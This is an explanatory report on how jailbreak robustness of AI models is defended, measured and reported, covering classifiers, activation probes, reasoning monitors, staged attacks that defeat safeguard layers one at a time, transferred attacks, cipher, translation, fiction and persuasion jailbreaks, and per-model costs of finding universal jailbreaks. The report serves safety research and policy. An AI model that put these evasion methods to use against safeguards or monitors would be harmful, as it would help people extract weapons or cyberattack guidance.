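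Paid red-teamers may also miss what stronger attackers can find. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two exchange classifiers in sequence, with automated tools and a great deal of effort. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, with less than a 5% loss of ability. Anthropic's classifiers have made jailbreaks much harder to find, but a well-resourced attacker can still find them.

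### Newer probes

Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones, partly because a harmful passage of 20 tokens hardly changes a score averaged over a document of 10,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest score of any single token or short stretch of text.

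Their system also gives the probe two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With 8% of cases going to the language model, the combined system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

However, Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their probes are useful mainly against people who make harmful requests but have little skill at evading detection. The probes are probably still worth having, since no stronger defence is needed to stop an attacker who gives up after a few refusals.

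In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a probe they built for Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a small memory that it updates after every token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. The researchers also labelled each passage of a conversation separately, so the probe can learn that a request is harmful and the refusal that follows it is not.

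They set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text. When they replayed adaptive attacks that Gray Swan had made against Beam, the estimated share that succeeded fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But those attacks were adapted to Beam, not to the probe. An attacker who could see the probe's effects and adjust to them might do considerably better, as Derya and Sunar did against JBShield with access to the model's parameters.

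### Reading the model's reasoning and the account's history

If Gleave could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads both the model's answer and the reasoning that many models now write out first. He says FAR.AI's testers can usually jailbreak the model, but "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. Even when they get a model to disguise its answer, it usually still reasons in plain words. As a second layer, he would train the model to reason about refusals, which improves its decisions and gives the monitor more to read.

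Attackers can try to fool the monitor too. Gleave was surprised that appeals to authority, which work on chatbots much as they do on credulous people, also work on some of the separate safeguards. The monitor also works only if the model reasons in readable text, and companies might one day train models to reason in internal numbers instead. At a FAR.AI workshop, participants resisted a proposal that companies merely notify one another before training such a model, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

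The outermost layer is review of an account's history. Gleave suggests that accounts could earn a reputation. A system might then be more lenient with established customers than with new ones on dual-use questions. For now, attackers can open new accounts or buy access from resellers. Even legitimate resellers such as OpenRouter don't seem to tell AI companies which customer sent a request. Gleave proposes that resellers pass on an anonymous identifier for each customer, and that customers pay a deposit of perhaps $500 so that each ban costs the attacker money.

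### Why layers help less than multiplication suggests

Suppose a company has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

or 0.1%. Three mediocre layers would then be as good as one excellent layer.

But some attacks are likely to fool every layer for the same reason, for instance because the request has a convincing innocent explanation. Let *c* be the share of attacks that defeat all three layers together, and let each layer independently miss a share *q* of the others. The share that gets through is then

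$$c+(1-c)\,q^{3}$$

Consider three layers that each miss 10% of attacks overall. A share *c* of attacks gets past all three, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If *c* is 1%, the three layers together let through about 1.1% of attacks, roughly ten times as many as if all their failures were independent. If *c* is 5%, they let through about 5%, so the second and third layers only halve the failures of the first. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would make almost no difference. An adaptive attacker will also search for the attacks that every layer misses.

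Sharma and colleagues measured what each of their layers added, using a sample of the requests from their red-teaming programme:

| Protection | Attack success rate over sampled requests |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even without protection because participants had often changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six in seven of the remainder, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what was left. So the layers catch different attacks to some extent, but these are recorded attacks that nobody redesigned for each combination of layers.

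Gleave thinks a single good layer might catch 80% of attacks or more, but that further layers bring diminishing returns because even quite different designs tend to fail on the same attacks. He would therefore rather have a few strong layers than many weak ones. He worries about probes in particular because a probe relies on the same activations as the model it protects, so an attack that distorts them may defeat both.

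Cunningham and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also reduced successful attacks more than combining two classifiers did. Both findings can be true, because Gleave compares the probe with the protected model, while Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an outside classifier. A probe may add little to a model's own refusals but a lot to a classifier that reads only text.

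### Attacking the layers one at a time

Multiplying the layers' failure rates also works only if an attacker has to get past every layer at once. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one attempt in a hundred. Getting past all three at once would take about a million attempts on average. If the attacker can solve each layer separately and then combine the solutions, it would take only about 300.

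McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *STACK*. They protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and tuned each version of the system to refuse 15% of harmless queries. Few companies would accept such a high rate, so the setting favoured the defence. They used a set of unambiguously harmful requests to exclude answers that might have a legitimate use.

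The three conventional attacks tested never worked against the strongest classifiers. An attack that defeats the layers in stages succeeded on 71% of the test requests, close to its success rate with no classifiers. That was still lower than the best conventional attack's rate on the unprotected model, because the parts of the staged attack interfered with one another and sometimes made the model's answers less useful. The classifiers therefore gave partial protection even when the attack got past them.

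McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a stand-in system and used it against the real one, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. To save time, they chose the best versions by trying them on the real system's individual layers. They think an attacker without that access could test versions against the whole system, but they did not try this. The staged attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost about $1,500 at $3 an hour, and the transferred one took 15 hours, or about $45.

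McKenzie and colleagues propose that companies hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look the same whichever layer they come from, and every request should go through every layer, since otherwise the response time can reveal where it stopped. When they wrote, Claude Opus 4's responses disclosed which component had blocked a query, and users could infer it for GPT-5. The researchers found weaknesses in both systems by attacking their components. They also advise companies to train safeguards on private data and not to release the safeguards or closely related models, so that it is harder for attackers to develop attacks on a similar system and transfer them.

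The 71% figure applies to a fairly simple system. Its output classifier read only complete answers, whereas Anthropic's scores an answer as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against such a classifier. Their experiment also had nobody monitoring the accounts. A company might have noticed the staged attack because it needed so many queries, but the transferred attack needed only about 40 per request. The researchers also switched off Qwen's written reasoning, so they did not test the monitor that Gleave values most.

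## How robustness is measured and how companies report it

The results so far are in different units and can't be converted into one another. The staged attack in *STACK* succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, Anthropic counted 5.1 high-risk jailbreaks per million attempts, and one tester needed 100 hours to get all eight answers past an exchange classifier. Each figure also depends on choices the tester made.

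### Attempts and goals

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of goals, where a goal is one harmful request that the attacker wants answered. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* writes the share of goals as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some attempt}\ t\le K\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of goals, *K* is the number of attempts allowed on each, *q*<sub>i</sub> is a goal, and *y*<sub>it</sub> is the model's answer on attempt *t*. The judge *J* returns 1 for a success, and the bold **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

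If a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten requests and gets ten harmful answers, the rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per goal, meaning the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, is 10% if all ten answers were to the same request and 100% if each request got one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken for Reflection AI's model Beam. Reflection AI attacked Beam with an automated search tool called Shade, and attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios in biology and chemistry, but a persistent search could break most of those in cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. Reflection AI warns that the rate per attempt shows how often an attack works, not whether anyone can break the model, because Shade is designed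 to try many unpromising approaches.

The rate per goal can only rise as *K* grows, so a tester who picks *K* after seeing the results can pick a flattering one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, recommends choosing several values in advance and publishing the results for all of them. It notes that the resulting curve describes a model combined with a particular attack and judge, not the model alone. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that attack success grew slowly, at a polynomial rate, as they drew more answers from a model, but exponentially once they added adversarial text to the prompt. A company that only repeats plain requests therefore can't predict what a real attack would achieve with the same number of tries.

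Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request beat one that sets it in a fictional story by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack had up to 25 answers to work with and the story attack had one. When both had at most five, the story attack won by 50 points. (The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

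*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds on a request only if all *k* attempts succeed. If an attack works on a given request 90% of the time, at least one of ten attempts is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all ten do is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The strict count suits attackers who need a jailbreak that works every time because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, unlike experts, who can recognize a bad answer and try again.

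### Hours, computing and money

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is closer to what a company wants to know, because it reflects how much persistence an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute times its own testers, and Davies uses those times to compare models and kinds of harm. However, this time depends on the testers' skill and tools, and it doesn't apply to people who copy a jailbreak someone else has found.

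If nobody succeeds, the hours give only a lower limit. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a jailbreak that got all eight answers. Suppose that such jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, once every *H* hours on average. The chance of 1,700 fruitless hours is then

$$e^{-1700/H}$$

This probability is 18% if *H*, the average number of hours these testers would need, is 1,000. It falls below 5% only if *H* is under about 570. The result is therefore good evidence that the average is more than 570 hours, but it doesn't show that the average is 1,700.

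Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring an attacker's effort in terms of the computing power used. In their hypothetical example, someone asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

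To capture the difference, they add up the arithmetic operations that the attacker's programs, the target model and the judge perform. Let *R*(λ) be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and let *C*(λ) be the average computing per request up to that point. Their main measure is

$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

or the computing needed before the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If it never gets that far, the cost counts as infinite.

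On a standard set of 200 harmful requests, an attack that uses ready-made templates succeeded within ten steps on 99% of requests to the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and 94% of requests to the largest. Succeeding on half of the requests took 2.8 times as much computing with the largest model as with the smallest, and 20 times as much for an attack that searches using the model's parameters. Some of that increase comes from the model's size rather than its resistance, because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and needs about 14 times as much computing to process the same text. If the model runs on a company's servers, the attacker pays the price the company charges rather than paying for the computing directly.

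Extra safety training for another small model, Qwen3-4B, had opposite effects on two attacks. An attacker model that rewrites requests succeeded within ten steps 75% of the time, down from 98%, but the parameter-based attack succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. A company that tested only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, and on 90% after two further training stages that its developers intended as improvements.

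All these attacks needed little computing power. One run through the 200 requests took between half an hour and ten hours on a single graphics processor, or nine seconds to three minutes per request. For someone attacking a hosted model, expertise and the risk of losing an account probably matter more than computing power. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a broader measure, the money spent to find a reliable jailbreak.

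### What counts as a success

Each of these measures relies on a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. The crudest judge searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Others are classifiers trained on people's preferences, or general language models with written scoring instructions.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares one judge of each type on eight attacks. Each attack used 50 requests on each of three open-weight models, for a total of 150 cases per attack.

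| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating requests into uncommon languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Setting requests in a fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Using persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation scores highest of the eight attacks with two of the judges and lowest with the language-model judge. The main reason seems to be that the attacked models treated the request as a translation exercise. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor anything useful.

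The language model counted as successful many fictional and persuasive attacks that the classifier rejected, so it is not simply the strictest judge. The table does not show which judge was right. Researchers would need hand-labelled answers to measure how often each judge wrongly reports a success or misses one.

A judge's mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts at a request. A model that never gave a harmful answer could then appear to fail on most requests. Judges therefore need to be checked over as many attempts as the test allows, not just on single answers.

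Even with a perfect judge, measured success rates would be noisy. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 out of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. With 50 requests, as in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the same success rate would give an interval of about 36% to 64%. With samples this small, a defence that seems to lower the rate by ten points may have had no effect.

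Beyer and colleagues also ran one well-known automated attack on one model while varying details that papers often leave out, such as the formatting of the conversation and the model's numerical precision. Every version was a reasonable attempt at the same experiment, but the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without the model's standard opening instructions.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

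A judge may also accept a detailed answer that is wrong. Checking instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise, and researchers can't follow them to see whether they work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The researchers trained or instructed some models to refuse mathematics or biology. For others, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs and similar subjects, which triggered the models' existing refusals. They kept a reworded problem only if the model could solve a matching version about unicorns or magic potions, so that odd wording alone would not explain a wrong answer.

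They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The calculation leaves out refusals, because counting them as wrong answers would make an attack that often fails look like one that lowers the model's accuracy. If a model normally solves 90% of problems but solves 45% of those it attempts when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

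Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak, mostly on Llama 3.1 models, and found that the "jailbreak tax", the resulting loss of accuracy, varied widely. Some attacks that rewrite the request got past the refusals but reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. A jailbreak with a high success rate could therefore produce answers that were almost worthless or almost as accurate as those the model gives without an attack.

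The tax has since shrunk for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them disguised the text in a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. For the automated attack that evaded Anthropic's classifiers, the tax on Opus 4.6 was 2%.

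This is partly because weaker models often fail to decode the cipher, so they never reach the question. Jailbreaks also impair reasoning more than recall. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on difficult science questions but by only 12.0% on questions that mostly test knowledge of biology.

The attacks and questions behind the 92% and 2% figures differed, and some attacks in the 2025 study already had almost no tax, so the two figures do not show a trend. Multiple-choice questions are also far easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40% on average. Still, the risk depends on the best attack, and the researchers advise companies not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

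### What the companies publish

Readers could interpret almost any of these figures if they knew the attack, the number of attempts, the judge and the safeguards in use. System cards rarely let them compare companies on all four. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish extensive tests, but they use different sets of attacks and report results in different units. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. The table compares this card with OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra, Reflection AI's report on Beam, and FAR.AI's outside test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

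| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Beam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Harmful requests, red-teaming, prompt injection | Cyber jailbreaks, automated red-teaming | Automated search | A public jailbreak and two simple techniques |
| Static or adaptive | Static sets plus red-teaming | Static sets plus new automated attacks | Adaptive | One static, two devised for the test |
| Main result | No critical-severity jailbreak found | Refused 91.5% of requests in a cyber jailbreak set | Attempts rarely succeeded, but most scenarios outside biology and chemistry were breakable | 98% to 100% attack success in every subject |
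| System under test | Fable with its safeguards; Mythos for general harmful requests | The model's own refusals | The model during development | The model through DeepSeek's hosted service |
| Outside testers | Some, though staff ran most tests | Yes | Gray Swan | FAR.AI ran the whole test |

The DeepSeek column shows how much a robustness score depends on the choice of attack. The model refused every direct request from Struppek and colleagues, so a system card that reported only direct requests could have given it a perfect score.

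OpenAI's figure comes from a more demanding test, because every request in its set came with a jailbreak. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the same requests, so the share of failures fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement on those jailbreaks, but the figure doesn't account for the classifiers and account reviews that protect the product. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then attacked it with its latest automated red-teamers.

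OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost over $1 million, which few outsiders could afford. The figure is evidence of OpenAI's diligence, but it doesn't measure how robust the model was, because a long search can find many jailbreaks or none.

Results also depend on which version of a system the company tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better on the company's chat site, where it receives extra safety instructions. Readers can't infer from either result how Fable 5.1 performs behind its stricter biology and cybersecurity classifiers.

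Anthropic replaced both versions in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again offering Fable to all users and Mythos only to organisations it approves. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers many results from tests of biological capability and then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, without making clear what higher number would have changed the decision. The same complaint would apply to any robustness figure that a company publishes without first setting a target.

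### Anthropic's severity scale

The phrase "no critical-severity jailbreak" refers to the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted in mid-2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, after the US government had prompted Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. The scale grades individual jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A company can therefore truthfully report that no critical jailbreak has been found even if someone has found a high-severity one.

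The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A top score means that it produces expert-level work or makes experts much faster.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that helps with only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
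- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level, which it can then raise but not lower. It can raise the level if, for instance, the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

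Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in popular logging software that let attackers take control of a huge number of servers. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given attackers a serious new capability. Today the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would drop to CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

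This is a sensible way to measure danger, and it captures something that an attack success rate doesn't, but it is a poor way to track robustness. A jailbreak that unlocks Fable 5's hacking skills should score lower now than it would have in June, even if Fable's safeguards are no stronger, because attackers can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. As open-weight models improve, a company could report fewer severe jailbreaks each year without improving its safeguards.

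The baseline is also open to dispute. A company could argue that a jailbreak of its model matters little because rival models can do the same thing, and its rivals could argue the same about theirs. The scale is still a draft and covers only cybersecurity, and companies that use it currently grade their own failures.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Outsiders who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to do so. Both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table also shows the companies' risk assessment grades in the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. A C+ meant that a company's tests varied in quality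 and had little outside input.

| Company | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confidential bounty for weapons; open, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Confidential bounty for weapons | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its programme for security flaws; feedback buttons in its products | C+ |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme for security flaws | D+ |
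| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bounty; an email address | D− |

Reporting jailbreaks to the email address may not achieve much. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google's feedback buttons let a user flag a bad answer but not describe the technique that produced it. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

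Researchers who join the bounties have to accept strict confidentiality. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. Some secrecy is justified because criminals could use a published jailbreak until the company blocks it. But many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn the other companies. The terms also distort the public evidence, because a company can announce that its model withstood a bounty while researchers who broke another model may have to stay silent.

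Companies may have further reasons to play down reports. They grade the severity themselves, often by unpublished rules, and admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect, without direct evidence, that some companies would rather not acknowledge a report because a record of known dangers could help someone sue them for negligence. Even though Gleave's organisation tests models for several of these companies, he finds that they dispute severity and set their own deadlines for fixes.

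Anthropic's cyber channel is more open than its weapons bounty. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5 rather than to the size of the risk. Another possible explanation is that publishing cyber flaws also helps defenders, who can repair their software, while publishing a recipe for a pathogen helps defenders less. That would justify hiding harmful answers and full prompts, but not permanently banning people from saying that a jailbreak existed.

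They want confidentiality to end, at least for general descriptions, once a company has had time to fix the problem. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but the tool depends on companies choosing to respond.

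### What the law requires

Anthropic names two sets of rules in its September card: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The EU code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models. They promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. Before releasing a model, they send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks, tests and safeguards, normally with input from independent evaluators. The public may see only a summary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

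California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, to summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety. Neither the code nor the California law specifies how to measure robustness, so a company can choose its own attacks, judge and number of attempts and still comply.

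Both also require companies to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. But these duties mostly concern harm that has occurred or dangerous behaviour by the model itself. If a researcher discovered a universal jailbreak and nobody had used it to hurt anyone, it would not normally count as an incident. Under the EU code, a company might have to update its report to the AI Office if the discovery undermined its case that the model's risks were acceptable. The company would judge this itself and would not have to tell the public.

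## How hard current models are to jailbreak

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But some systems took AISI's experts much longer to break than others.

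Two tests on biological misuse show the most striking difference. In the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. In the second, on a system released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The UK government described the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. However, the longer attack still took only about one working day, and the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, which may have come from different companies.

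Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on other recent systems. Even the well-defended systems were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, partly because some companies build monitors for only one kind of misuse. AISI also found that defenses were uneven within a subject, where a system answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

AISI found little evidence for its hypothesis that more capable models might resist attacks better even without extra safeguards. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The competition tested AI agents on many kinds of harmful request, so the figure may not hold for requests about weapons in particular. AISI concludes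 that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Greater capability can even help an attacker, for instance if the model can decode a request that a weaker monitor can't.

### A test that names the companies

AISI's trends report doesn't name the systems, so customers can't use it to choose between them. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, names the models and tests them all with the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

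Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The collection consists of 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that put more pressure on the model, 17 ways of disguising the content and 6 fixed follow-up messages. They rewrote most of the techniques, because companies tend to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

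The attacks had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's motive, and half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where harmful requests overlap more with legitimate work.

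Trying every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues eliminated weak attacks early. They first tried each attack on eight goals in each domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it did so again, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%).

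A language model judged each answer on whether it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful detail. To check the judge, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 89%. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The leaderboard is therefore more likely to undercount jailbreaks than to overcount them.

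This matters most in biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge is probably better at recognising the full answers that a strong jailbreak produces, since ten attacks passed the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

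The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen attacks (of 500) | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The judge's errors probably don't explain the zeros. FAR.AI's red-teamers read 100 random answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models, and found no successful jailbreak that the judge had missed. Timm and colleagues also ran the full set of attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreaks for either.

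Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly used a few effective techniques. The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

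### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The average for cyberattacks alone was $24, and FAR.AI found no jailbreak that was universal in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain tested, but the technical results don't support that.

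An average can mislead if many of the jailbreaks are variations on one idea, and an attacker needs only one that works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an imaginary attacker who tries random combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on about a hundred to make sure that it is reliable. The expected cost is roughly

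$$c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{n}{W}\cdot r$$

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first test, and *n* is the number of attacks in the pool. *W* is the number of attacks expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try *n*/*W* attacks, on average, to find one that works. The factor *r* is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they resemble one another.

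A pool can contain no working attacks by chance, even if a few would be expected. If the expected number were 3, the probability of finding none would be *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. Timm and colleagues therefore set *W* to 3 when no attack works, rather than to zero, which would make the cost infinite. With a pool of 1,000, the attacker would have to try at least 333 attacks on average. Testing them would cost about $14,000, which is the lower limit.

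| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
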